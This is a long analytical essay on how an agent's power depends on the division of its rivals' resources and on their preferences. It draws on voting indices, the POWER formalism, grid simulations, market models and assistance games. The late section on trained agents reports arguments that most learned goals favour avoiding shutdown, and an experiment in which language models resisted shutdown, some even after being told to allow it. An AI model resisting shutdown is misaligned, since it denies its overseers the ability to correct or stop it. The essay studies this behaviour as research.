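If one person owns the other 70 votes, the holder of 30 has no power, whatever anyone wants. If two owners hold 35 each, the holder of 30 has power only when those two disagree. Suppose that in one company they are sisters who agree on 95 per cent of resolutions, and in another they are hostile investment funds that agree on 10 per cent. The holder of 30 is then decisive on 5 per cent of resolutions in the first company and 90 per cent in the second, although its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 in both.

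Preferences can also reverse which of two divisions of the rival votes gives a holder more power. On the absolute Banzhaf measure, the holder of 30 votes has more power against seven holders of 10 (about 0.71) than against two holders of 35 (0.5). But if all seven small holders vote the same way on 95 per cent of resolutions, the holder of 30 can be decisive on at most 5 per cent of them, and would be better off facing the two hostile funds.

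An a priori power index of zero is more informative than a positive one. If the rules and holdings never allow a voter to be decisive, other voters' preferences cannot change that. A positive index shows only that some combination of votes would make the voter decisive, and the other voters may never want to vote that way.

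## Whether one agent's gain in power is another's loss

Suppose three people hold 30, 70 and 0 of a company's 100 votes, and the holder of 70 gives half of them to the person with none. The three Shapley–Shubik indices change from 0, 1 and 0 to 1/3 each. They add up to 1 in both cases, so the other two people together gain what the giver loses. The absolute Banzhaf measures change from 0, 1 and 0 to 1/2 each, so their total rises from 1 to 1½. Shareholders can therefore only divide a fixed total of power among themselves under the Shapley–Shubik index, whereas the total can grow under the absolute Banzhaf measure.

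### The dispute over zero-sum power

Political theorists call power zero-sum if one agent's gain always means an equal loss for others, and variable-sum if agents can also gain or lose power together. In *Elements of Law*, Hobbes treated power as zero-sum between people in conflict. He wrote that equal powers destroy one another, so a person's power is only the amount by which it exceeds an opponent's.

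Many scholars of war agree that one state's gain in power is another's loss. Read cites the realist Robert Gilpin, who accepted that two states can both grow richer but held that they cannot both gain power. This makes sense if power is the ability to win a war, because two enemies who both double their armies may have much the same chances of winning as before. But Read points out that a state's power in peacetime would then also have to depend on its chance of winning some future war. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that military force is irrelevant to many disagreements between states, including some about trade.

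Political scientists who studied power within the United States also came to see it as zero-sum, but for a different reason. Dahl's definition of power-over does not require a conflict. To apply it, though, researchers had to work out what people would have done if nobody had exercised power over them. Open conflicts with a winner and a loser gave them the clearest evidence of this. Read argues that this choice of evidence turned a neutral definition into a zero-sum one.

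In 1974 Steven Lukes defined power over people as affecting them in a way contrary to their interests. By 2005 he had changed his mind and treated harmful power as a special case, which he called domination. Read suggests a reason for the change. People who resist oppression need power too, including some power over one another. If power always harmed those subject to it, successful resistance could only replace one set of dominators with another.

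The sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the fullest variable-sum theory in 1957 and 1963, in reply to C. Wright Mills, who had claimed that a small elite was gathering power in the United States. Parsons compared power to money and credit. If depositors trust a bank, it can lend their savings to firms whose investments make the whole economy richer. Similarly, citizens who trust a government can take on new obligations to it that let it pursue shared goals. His main example was the growth of the American government under the New Deal.

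The comparison also explains how everyone can lose power at once. A bank collapses if too many depositors withdraw their money at the same time, and Parsons thought McCarthyism had damaged trust in government in a similar way. He also allowed that in a static system, with no new trust or investment, one person's gain is another's loss.

Read's main criticism is that Parsons explains how a political system gains power but not whether its members do. He compares Parsons to an economist who can measure national income but knows nothing about the typical household's income. Michael Mann, another sociologist, used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, which appeared around 3000 BC. These states had enormous new powers, but Mann thought most of their inhabitants were worse off because they could no longer leave.

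Baldwin's version of the variable-sum view does apply to particular agents. He points out that A's ability to influence B can increase at the same time as B's ability to influence A. On Emerson's account of dependence, this happens whenever two agents come to need each other more, as when two firms each start to rely on the other's parts.

The dispute is partly about how to define power. Anyone who measures power by shares of a total will find that it is zero-sum, because shares always add up to 1. If power is instead the ability to bring about outcomes one might want, whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends on what the agents want and what they can do to one another.

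### POWER with several players

In 2021 Stavrianos and Turner extended POWER from single agents to games. They first fix a strategy for every player. A player's POWER is then the best expected payoff the player could get against the others' strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have:

POWERᵢ(σ) = E[maxₐ *f*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here σ lists everyone's strategies, and σ₋ᵢ is the same list without player *i*'s. The letter *t* stands for one of player *i*'s possible goals, *a* is an action, and *f*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff from that action. E means the average over possible goals.

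Stavrianos gives the example of someone working on a project with a team. This person has a lot of POWER if the others carry out every request, and very little if they sabotage every request.

Turner first considered defining a player's power as what the player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts. By that definition, someone with 30 votes would have no power against 70 people with one vote each, since all 70 could vote the other way. The definition he and Stavrianos adopted depends on what the other players actually do, so we have to know or predict their strategies before we can calculate anyone's POWER.

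### A theorem about constant-sum games

Suppose the players' payoffs add up to the same number, *c*, whatever they do and whatever goals they have. Stavrianos and Turner proved that the players' POWERs then add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* if and only if the strategies form an equilibrium.

The proof compares what each player could get with what each player does get. Let *U*ᵢ be player *i*'s expected payoff from the strategies in σ. The player's best response must do at least as well as their present strategy, so:

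POWERᵢ ≥ *U*ᵢ

Adding this up over all the players gives:

total POWER ≥ *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … = *c*

The two sides are equal only if every player's POWER equals their expected payoff. Then no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

We can check this with the earlier coin game, in which the first player wins if the faces match. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, so *c* is 0. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The first player's best response earns |2*q* − 1|, and the second's earns |2*p* − 1|, so:

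total POWER = |2*p* − 1| + |2*q* − 1|

If both always show heads, the total is 2, because the first player is already winning and the second could win by switching to tails. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can gain by switching, and the total is 0.

Now suppose that only the first player chooses at random, while the second always shows heads. The first player's POWER is 1, because it could still win every time by showing heads. The second's is 0, because its opponent is no longer predictable. A player's POWER depends on the others' strategies, so playing better does not raise it. In a constant-sum game, better play can only reduce others' opportunities.

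The theorem describes complete opposition and leaves open what happens between people whose goals are unrelated. If each player's payoff depends only on the outcome and their own goal, changing one player's goal alone changes the total payoff. To keep the total constant in a two-player game, the other player's goal must become the exact opposite of the new one.

### Whether bad play creates power

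Daniel Kokotajlo objected that, under this definition, total POWER increases as everyone plays worse. This comes close to implying that everyone would be better off playing badly, which cannot be true in a constant-sum game. He suggested a separate concept of "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total.

Turner replied that this would make a quantity that varies look constant. When people play badly, each has more chances to exploit the others' mistakes, and he thought the higher total correctly reflected this.

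Turner's reply is convincing if power is an ability. When both players always show heads, the loser has a payoff of −1 but could have had 1. However, the two players cannot both use their POWER, because the formula calculates each player's POWER with the other's strategy held fixed. Similarly, each of the friends ordering a pizza in Tarsney's example could have any pizza, but they cannot all have different ones. So we should be careful about describing total POWER as an amount of power that a group has.

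### Why the theorem does not settle the question of division

The theorem compares different strategies in the same game. To find out whether the division of rivals' resources matters, we have to compare games that differ in the agents' resources.

Tullock's contests show that, in a constant-sum game, an agent's power may or may not depend on how resources are divided among its rivals. Suppose everyone wants the prize and commits all they have, so that each contestant's POWER is their chance of winning. These chances always add up to 1, so one contestant's gain is always the others' loss. When the exponent in Tullock's formula is 1, splitting one rival's 70 units evenly between two people does not change the chance of an agent with 30 units. When the exponent is 2, the same split raises the agent's chance from 0.16 to 0.27.

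Most games are neither constant-sum nor games in which everyone receives the same payoff. Stavrianos proposed a measure of how far the players' interests conflict in such games. It is the sum of the best payoffs each player could get if everyone else cooperated, minus the highest total payoff the players could reach together.

In the earlier example of two people sharing a network, each could at best have no delay, but the best they can do together is a delay of 1 millisecond each, so the measure is 2. It would be 0 if they always had the same delay. The measure's size depends on the units of each player's utility, so it is hard to compare between games. Stavrianos expected power to become scarcer as players' goals diverge, but proved this only for the constant-sum case.

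### Experiments on a small grid

In *Instrumental convergence*, part of a series of forum posts, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used computer simulations to study agents with unrelated goals. Their first two-agent experiment used a three-by-three grid. One agent represents a human and the other an artificial intelligence that learns much faster. Each can be in any cell, including the one the other occupies, so there are 81 possible states.

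The simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a goal for each agent from a joint distribution, so that the two goals can be identical, unrelated or something in between. A goal gives each of the 81 states a reward between 0 and 1.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of goals, and average the value that each agent gets from each starting state.

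The AI's POWER is therefore its best attainable value, as in the theorem, but the human's is not, because the human's policy was designed for a world in which the AI moved at random. Harris and his co-author did not let both agents optimise against each other because a game can have several equilibria, each with different values of POWER.

They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together, and a negative correlation means states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

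| Correlation between the agents' goals | Correlation between their POWERs |
|---|---|
| 0 | about −0.5 |
| about 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

When the goals were unrelated, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. When the goals were identical, the human had slightly more POWER when the AI, which had the more effective policy, held the better position in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914).

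The figure of 0.2 depends on how the experimenters mixed the goals. For a correlation of 0.2, they gave the agents identical goals in a fifth of the draws and unrelated goals in the rest. Another way of producing the same correlation could give a different result.

The conflict between agents with unrelated goals also depends on what the goals are about. As Harris and simonsdsuo explain, each reward applies to a pair of positions, so the human sees a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves. If each agent cared only about its own cell, neither would affect the other on this grid, and the correlation between their POWERs would be zero. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated goals can lead to conflict when agents care about the same things, such as where both of them are, but not that unrelated goals are enough by themselves.

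### When agents can block each other

The third post in the series used a 31-cell maze and agents with unrelated goals. The agents could again share a cell in one version but not in the other, where they could get in each other's way.

| Agents and their discount rate γ | POWER correlation if they can share a cell | POWER correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
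| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents' interests conflicted less when the agents could block each other's paths. Each had fewer options when it stood next to the other, so both had a reason to stay apart. In one position with the agents side by side, the human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 once the AI could block its path.

Far-sighted agents conflicted more, mainly because of a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze. The AI had its highest POWER where it could trap the human in this corridor, and the human had relatively little POWER there. The pattern appeared fairly suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9. An agent that cares little about the future gains almost nothing from trapping another.

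Harris and his co-author acknowledge that their conclusions rest on particular examples, not a systematic study. They drew rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards are often rare and very unequal. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI moved while the human was learning. They add that correlation is a poor guide to whether real goals are compatible, because two goals can be highly correlated overall even when one agent's favourite outcome is among the other's worst.

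The experiments also don't test how dividing resources among rivals affects an agent's power, since each agent has only one rival. A negative correlation shows that the agents tend to prefer different states, but it doesn't show that one loses exactly as much as the other gains.

### Helping one agent at another's expense

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related question with three agents: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander. It measures empowerment, which is how much information an agent's next few moves give about the state that follows. An agent whose moves make no difference to that state has no empowerment, even if it likes what happens, whereas POWER also counts good outcomes that the agent did not cause.

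The assistant moved boxes around on grids of five by five cells. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
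| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Helping the user often reduced the bystander's empowerment, but not always. An assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment harmed the bystander less when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The assistant that served an inferred goal made much more use of its ability to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect it treated the bystander's movements as interference.

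Whether the bystander loses power is judged by comparing the trained assistant with a random one. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner, trapped behind a box. A random assistant might move the box by accident, but the trained assistant leaves it there because moving it would not help the user. The bystander therefore has less empowerment than it would with a random assistant, which counts as a loss even though the trained assistant has taken nothing away.

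The researchers also trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user collected significantly less reward, so the conflict between them remained.

Other recent work tries to design machines that increase many people's power together. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) assigns log₂ *k* bits of power to someone who is sure to achieve whichever of *k* goals they choose. A new road that doubled the number of such goals for each of two people would give each one more bit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines such measures across people and over time, for a robot that forms no beliefs about what anyone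 wants. These measures don't fix the total amount of power, so whether people can gain together depends on the situation.

### When a rival's votes become an asset

The effect of shared goals is easiest to calculate in the company. Suppose the holder of 30 votes is equally likely to want a resolution to pass or fail, and gets a payoff of 1 if the result is the one it wants and 0 otherwise. Each rival wants the same result as the holder with probability *s*, independently of the other rivals, and votes accordingly.

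If one rival has the other 70 votes, that rival decides the result, so the holder's POWER is *s*. If two rivals have 35 votes each, the holder gets its way unless both disagree with it, so its POWER is 1 − (1 − *s*)².

| Chance that each rival agrees with the holder | Holder's POWER against one rival with 70 | Holder's POWER against two rivals with 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
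| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gain from dividing the rivals' votes is *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when the rivals are as likely to agree with the holder as not. The gain is zero if they always oppose the holder, because they defeat it however the votes are divided. It is also zero if they always agree, because the votes support the holder equally well whether one rival has them or two.

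Barry would call much of this luck. The holder's votes never decide the result against a single owner of 70. Against two owners of 35, they decide it with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is also zero when everyone agrees.

A shareholder who cares only about results may still prefer luck to control. Against one owner of 70, the holder of 30 gets its way 80 per cent of the time if that owner agrees with it on 80 per cent of resolutions. Against two owners of 35, each equally likely to agree or disagree with it, it gets its way only 75 per cent of the time, even though its votes then decide half of the resolutions.

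## When preferences are formed by experience or training

What an agent can get for its resources depends partly on what its rivals want. If owning more or less of something changes what people want, an earlier division of resources can still affect an agent's power after the resources have changed hands.

### Prices that depend on past wealth

In the invented market described earlier, A owns one unit of good X, while B and C own ten units of good Y between them. A spends 50% of its wealth on X, B spends 80% and C spends 20%. When B owns nine of the ten units of Y, a unit of X costs 14.8 units of Y. If B and C then divide Y equally and keep their tastes, the price falls to 10.

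Now suppose that B and C come to share the same taste while B is still the richer of the two. People might copy what they see others buying, for example, and the rich buy more. We assume that the new taste is the average of the old ones, weighted by wealth, so each of them now spends this fraction of its wealth on X:

(9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/10 = 0.74

Together, B and C still spend 7.4 units of Y on X, so the price is still 14.8. Because both now spend the same fraction of their wealth on X, the price stays at 14.8 even if they divide Y equally. After an equal division, A still sells half a unit of X for 7.4 units of Y, but would have got only 5 if tastes had not changed. If B had owned only one unit of Y when their tastes converged, both would spend 0.26 of their wealth on X, and the price would be 5.2 however they later divided Y.

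If applied after the tastes had converged, the fixed-total test would show that the present division of Y makes no difference to A. It would not detect that A's terms of trade still depend on how Y was divided when B and C formed their tastes.

Tastes may converge only partly. If B and C each move a fraction λ of the way towards 0.74, the price after an equal division of Y is 10 + 4.8λ, or 12.4 if they move halfway. The price then depends on both the past and present divisions.

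The result depends on how tastes change. If B and C both adopted the simple average of their tastes, they would each spend half their wealth on X, and its price would be 10 whatever their past wealth. The example also assumes that A's taste never changes and that everyone takes prices as given. It shows that past wealth can affect present power, but not how often it does.

### Wanting less

People can also stop wanting what someone else controls, which Emerson calls "motivational withdrawal". If a child has only one playmate, and that playmate has other friends and keeps making demands, the child may lose interest in playing together. The playmate then has less power over the child. Emerson expects this to happen when the weaker party has no other way to improve its position, such as finding new friends or forming a coalition.

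Withdrawal differs from what Emerson calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party comes to mind the demands less but still wants what the stronger party controls. In one of his examples, a young woman badly wants to go on dates, and the man who occasionally takes her out makes demands that go against her values. If she stops caring about dating, he loses his power over her. If she changes her values instead, his present demands no longer trouble her, but he keeps his power and can make new demands. An observer might see no conflict in either case.

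The effect of dividing resources among an agent's rivals can reverse if people stop wanting what the agent offers. A bank with only one rival lender has considerable power over a builder. But after several years of harsh terms, the builder may lose interest in building. The bank then has less power over the builder than it would have in a town with many lenders, where the builder would have stayed in business.

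Emerson also asks whether people value physicists more than plumbers because physicists do more important work or because they are harder to replace. He suggests that a group's present values develop from the shortages it felt earlier. A profession might therefore keep some of its status after the shortage has ended.

The philosopher Jon Elster described a similar process, which he called adaptive preference formation, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want only what they can expect to get, and that their satisfaction is then a poor guide to how well off they are.

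It can also be a poor guide to their power. When a shareholder's rewards could be anywhere between 0 and 1, holding 30 of a company's 100 votes gave it a POWER of 1/2 against a single owner of the other 70 and just under 2/3 against seventy small shareholders.

Suppose the holder learns to be content with almost any result, so that each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1. Its POWER rises to 0.95 against the single owner and to just under 0.97 against the seventy. The holder can bring about the same results as before, even though it appears to have gained much power and the division of its rivals' votes appears to matter much less. To compare an agent's power before and after its preferences change, we should average over the same goals both times, or count the outcomes it could bring about, as Basteck and Lojkine do.

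### How markets and incentives shape wants

How people trade and work can also change their preferences. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) reviews research from several disciplines and identifies ways that economic institutions appear to shape people's tastes, their values and how they see their choices. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* includes this influence in a model of a whole economy, using the example of people whose attitudes to risk depend on their exposure to risk in markets.

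There is some experimental evidence for such effects. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found that people showed less concern for others in more anonymous settings. Market competition reduced this concern further, partly by encouraging opportunistic behaviour and partly through the effect of the market itself.

The division of resources may also affect power by changing how much people care about one another. A town with seventy bakers may have more competition and more anonymous dealings than a town with one baker whom everybody knows. If people in the first town come to care less about one another as a result, a customer who runs short of money may find it harder to get bread on credit there, even though there are more bakers to ask. This is only a conjecture, because Carpenter's experiment tested the effects of market features, not of different divisions of the same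 resources.

Incentives can also weaken people's willingness to help. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experimental studies of rewards and penalties meant to get people to contribute to public goods or help others. The incentives often worked less well than they would have on entirely selfish people, and sometimes led people to contribute or help less. This can happen if an incentive weakens people's altruism or sense of duty. In other cases, incentives and these motives strengthened each other.

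These findings also matter for Warr's result about voluntary contributions, which assumes that moving income between people does not change their tastes. If the government taxes one contributor to pay for a grant to another, both might come to see the sea wall as the government's responsibility and contribute less.

### Which preferences spread

Preferences can also become more or less common in a population depending on how well their holders do. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) traces to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. In these models, agents act on their preferences, but their material payoffs, such as money or food, determine which preferences spread. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) assumes, as is usual in this approach, that behaviour settles before the mix of preferences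 changes noticeably.

Suppose a melon grower has 50 melons and a rival has 100. The price of a melon is 90 minus the total number they sell, and unsold melons are worthless. If both growers care only about money, each sells 30 melons at a price of 30 and earns 900. Neither could earn more by selling a different number if the other still sold 30.

Now suppose that the first grower is spiteful and cares only about how much more it earns than its rivals. If it sells *x* melons and its rivals sell *Y*, this difference is:

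(*x* − *Y*)(90 − *x* − *Y*)

The difference is largest when *x* is 45, whatever *Y* is. A rival who knows the grower will sell 45 does best by selling 22.5. The price is then 22.5, and the spiteful grower earns 1,012.5, more than if it had cared only about money. But if the rival doesn't know about the spite and still sells 30, the price is only 15, and the spiteful grower earns 675.

The division of the rivals' melons affects these results. The table compares one rival who has 100 melons with two who have 50 each:

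| First grower | Earnings against one rival | Earnings against two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | 900 | 506 |
| Spiteful, and rivals know | 1,012.5 | 675 |
| Spiteful, and rivals do not know | 675 | 0 |

When rivals know the grower is spiteful, its spite raises its earnings by an eighth against one rival and by a third against two. When they don't know, its spite reduces its earnings by a quarter against one rival and to zero against two. How resources are divided among rivals can therefore affect which preferences spread, as well as how much an agent earns with the preferences it has.

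An agent that cares even slightly about something other than money can earn more money if others can see that preference. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains that such a preference directly lowers the agent's payoff but also changes how its opponent responds. If the grower sells 31 melons instead of 30 and its one rival still sells 30, the grower earns 899, a loss of 1. If the rival expects this and cuts its own sales to 29.5, the grower earns 914.5. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel developed this argument in 2007 for a wide range of games.

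Spite becomes less profitable as it spreads. Two growers who care only about the difference in their earnings each sell 45 melons, and the price falls to zero. Suppose growers meet in pairs, can see each other's preferences, and differ only in how much weight they give to the rival's losses. Spite then spreads until each grower values a loss of 3 to its rival as much as a gain of 1 to itself. Each earns about 759, less than the 900 they would earn if neither were spiteful. A grower who cared only about money would earn even less when paired with one of these spiteful growers, 729.

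This outcome depends on which preferences are possible. Tu and Juang (2018) write in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* that one contribution of a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya was to allow all possible preferences. A new type of grower could then sell only 22.5 melons when paired with its own type and otherwise behave like everyone else. Two such growers would earn 1,012.5 each when they meet, so their preferences would spread.

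The new type is vulnerable to mimics, a general problem that *Coevolution of deception and preferences* describes. A grower who passes for the new type but sells 33.75 melons earns about 1,139, while the deceived partner earns only 759.

If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, spite cannot change what a rival does, so the spiteful grower bears the direct loss and gains nothing. *Smart Transformations* (2015) quotes the view that the indirect approach then "leads to no new results", but shows that this may be too simple because people use the same preferences in many different games. It compares preferences by their average success across a class of games and finds that payoff maximisation is evolutionarily unstable under some simple assumptions about what agents know.

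### Fixed tastes and changed circumstances

Many changes in behaviour that look like changes in taste may be responses to changes in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists explain changes in behaviour this way, treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. In their account, prices include the time and other resources people use to produce what they ultimately want.

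For example, people who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker say that listeners want to appreciate music and that practice makes them better at it. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two, the experienced listener needs only half an hour for each unit. The listener therefore chooses more appreciation, without any change in taste. If they choose more than twice as much, they will also spend more hours listening.

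Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction in the opposite way. Past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so its price rises. Users who are reluctant to give up much euphoria take more heroin, but still get less euphoria than before. The theory also predicts that a tax will have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of a harmful good such as heroin, but a relatively large effect on the use of a good that people enjoy more with practice.

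We could explain the market for X and Y in the same way. If X is concert tickets, C may have learned from B how to appreciate concerts. C would then spend 0.74 of its wealth on tickets because each ticket gives it more of what it always wanted. The price would still be 14.8 after B and C divided Y equally, the same as if C's taste had changed.

The two explanations disagree about whether past wealth has an effect of its own. C's skill at listening is a resource because it helps C get what it wants. If we accept Stigler and Becker's account, the equal division of Y did not restore C's old position, because C now has a skill it lacked before. On that account, A's power depends only on fixed tastes and present resources, including skills. If C's taste has changed instead, present resources alone cannot explain the price.

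Emerson's lonely child can be interpreted in the same two ways. The child may have stopped wanting company, or may have become so good at solitary games that they are now a better alternative. Either change reduces the playmate's power.

Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and say that we should choose whichever of the two approaches gives more useful explanations. But some evidence would favour one. We could teach some people to appreciate concerts without letting them mix with rich concertgoers. If they then spent as much on tickets as people who had learned the same skills while living among rich concertgoers, we would not need to suppose that the concertgoers had changed anyone's taste.

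Another test would use a choice that requires no skill, such as whether to give money to a stranger. Researchers could randomly assign people to different markets and later offer them all this choice with the same amount of money. The stranger should be unable to respond, since people who have traded in a harsh market may give less because they expect worse treatment from others. If those people still gave less, a change in preferences would be the more natural explanation. That explanation would be more convincing if the difference lasted long after they had left the market.

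The weakness of Stigler and Becker's approach is that we can describe almost any lasting effect of experience as a gain or loss of skill. Their account of music is informative because we can test how well people recognise themes or follow a score. But if the only evidence of a skill is the change in behaviour it is supposed to explain, citing the skill doesn't explain the change.

### Goals narrowed by training

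POWER is an average over many possible goals, but training makes some goals more likely than others. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* leaves trained agents for later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to other kinds of decision-makers, including agents that learn from experience.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) then asked what happens when training rules out some goals. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was the best way to pursue it. For example, researchers trained an agent on the computer game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit this training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin,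 the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue to other states that it never visited in training. Training gives no information about the rewards in these states, so swapping the rewards of two of them in a training-compatible goal produces another training-compatible goal.

Suppose the discount rate γ is 0.9. Shutting down gives a single reward of 1, while another state gives a reward of 0.05 at every step that the agent stays there. Staying forever is worth 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5, so the agent prefers to shut down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.05 and staying is worth 10, so the agent prefers to stay.

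If the agent can keep returning to any of *n* states and cares enough about the future, each goal that favours shutting down has *n* swapped versions that favour continuing. Krakovna and Kramar show that these versions are all different, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour continuing. With three such states, that is at least three-quarters.

The paper turns this proportion into a probability by assuming that the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal. It describes this as a simplification that needs further study. It also assumes that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

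In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the assumption of equal probability is implausible because agents learn general features of situations. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, it would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away. Thorstad similarly objects that the earlier theorems about POWER do not model how agents acquire their values. Someone who prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her could not easily have had the opposite preference, although swapping the two values is mathematically simple.

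CoinRun shows that training can leave an important ambiguity in an agent's goal, but not that the remaining goals are equally likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

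These results are hard to explain if training leaves behaviour in new situations unconstrained. At least two of the models seem to have learned to follow instructions in general, including those about being shut down. But Grok 4 responded much less, so we cannot assume that training always produces the goals its designers intended. The experiment also doesn't show what the models ultimately wanted, since they may have continued only because the researchers asked them to solve the problems.

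How much the narrowing of goals matters depends partly on how much power an agent could gain. Tarsney argues that almost any goal gives an agent reason to want the ability to bring about nearly any outcome, unless the agent already expects a very good result or would have to give up a lot for that ability. We could therefore predict that an agent with a good chance of gaining such power would probably want it, even if we knew little about its training. When there are many powerful agents and none can hope to control everything, Tarsney thinks the general usefulness of power may be much less helpful for predicting what an agent will do.

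## When one agent learns or shapes what another wants

Knowing what other people want can be a resource. A seller who knows how badly a buyer wants something can charge more for it, provided the buyer cannot get it elsewhere.

### A buyer and one or two sellers

In an invented example, a buyer wants one umbrella, and two identical umbrellas are for sale. The buyer's value for an umbrella is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The umbrellas cost their sellers nothing. The sellers do not collude, and they name prices that the buyer can only accept or refuse.

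Suppose one seller owns both umbrellas and does not know the buyer's value. At a price of *p*, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is largest when *p* is 1/2. At that price, the buyer buys half the time and gains an average of 1/4 per purchase, so the buyer's overall average gain is 1/8. If the seller has learned the buyer's value, it can charge just below that value every time and leave the buyer with almost no gain.

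If two sellers each own an umbrella, they undercut each other until the price reaches zero. The buyer keeps the umbrella's full value, which is 1/2 on average. Knowing that value does not help either seller, because the other would undercut any price above zero.

| | Buyer's average gain from one seller | One seller's average earnings | Buyer's average gain from two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers do not know the buyer's value | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
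| Sellers know the buyer's value | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This comparison keeps the total at two umbrellas and leaves the buyer's own position unchanged. Dividing the umbrellas between two sellers raises the buyer's average gain by 3/8 if the sellers do not know the buyer's value, and by 1/2 if they do. The division therefore matters more to the buyer when sellers have learned that value.

Sometimes buyers can choose what to reveal about how much they value a good. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (2019) finds that a buyer facing a single seller never gains from being able to reveal either everything or nothing, and may lose. Being able to reveal partial information can help. Suppose a buyer who values an umbrella at 0.4 proves only that this value is below 1/2. The single seller would then cut the price from 1/2 to 1/4, and the buyer would gain 0.15 instead of not buying.

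When competing sellers offer different products, a buyer can benefit even from all-or-nothing evidence by using it to make them compete harder. For example, a customer who prefers one café could prove this to the other, which would then have to offer a large discount to attract them. The first café might have to cut its price in response.

### Learning in order to help

An agent that learns what someone wants can also use that knowledge to help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which later writers call an assistance game. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, but at first only the human knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring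 them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

In one of their examples, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and can make two items in total. The robot can then make 50 of each, or 90 of one kind. If they make *p* paperclips and *q* staples altogether, both receive:

payoff = θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, and making one of each is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, the robot will infer a strong preference for them and make 90 more, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by making one of each, giving up 0.02 at first to teach the robot.

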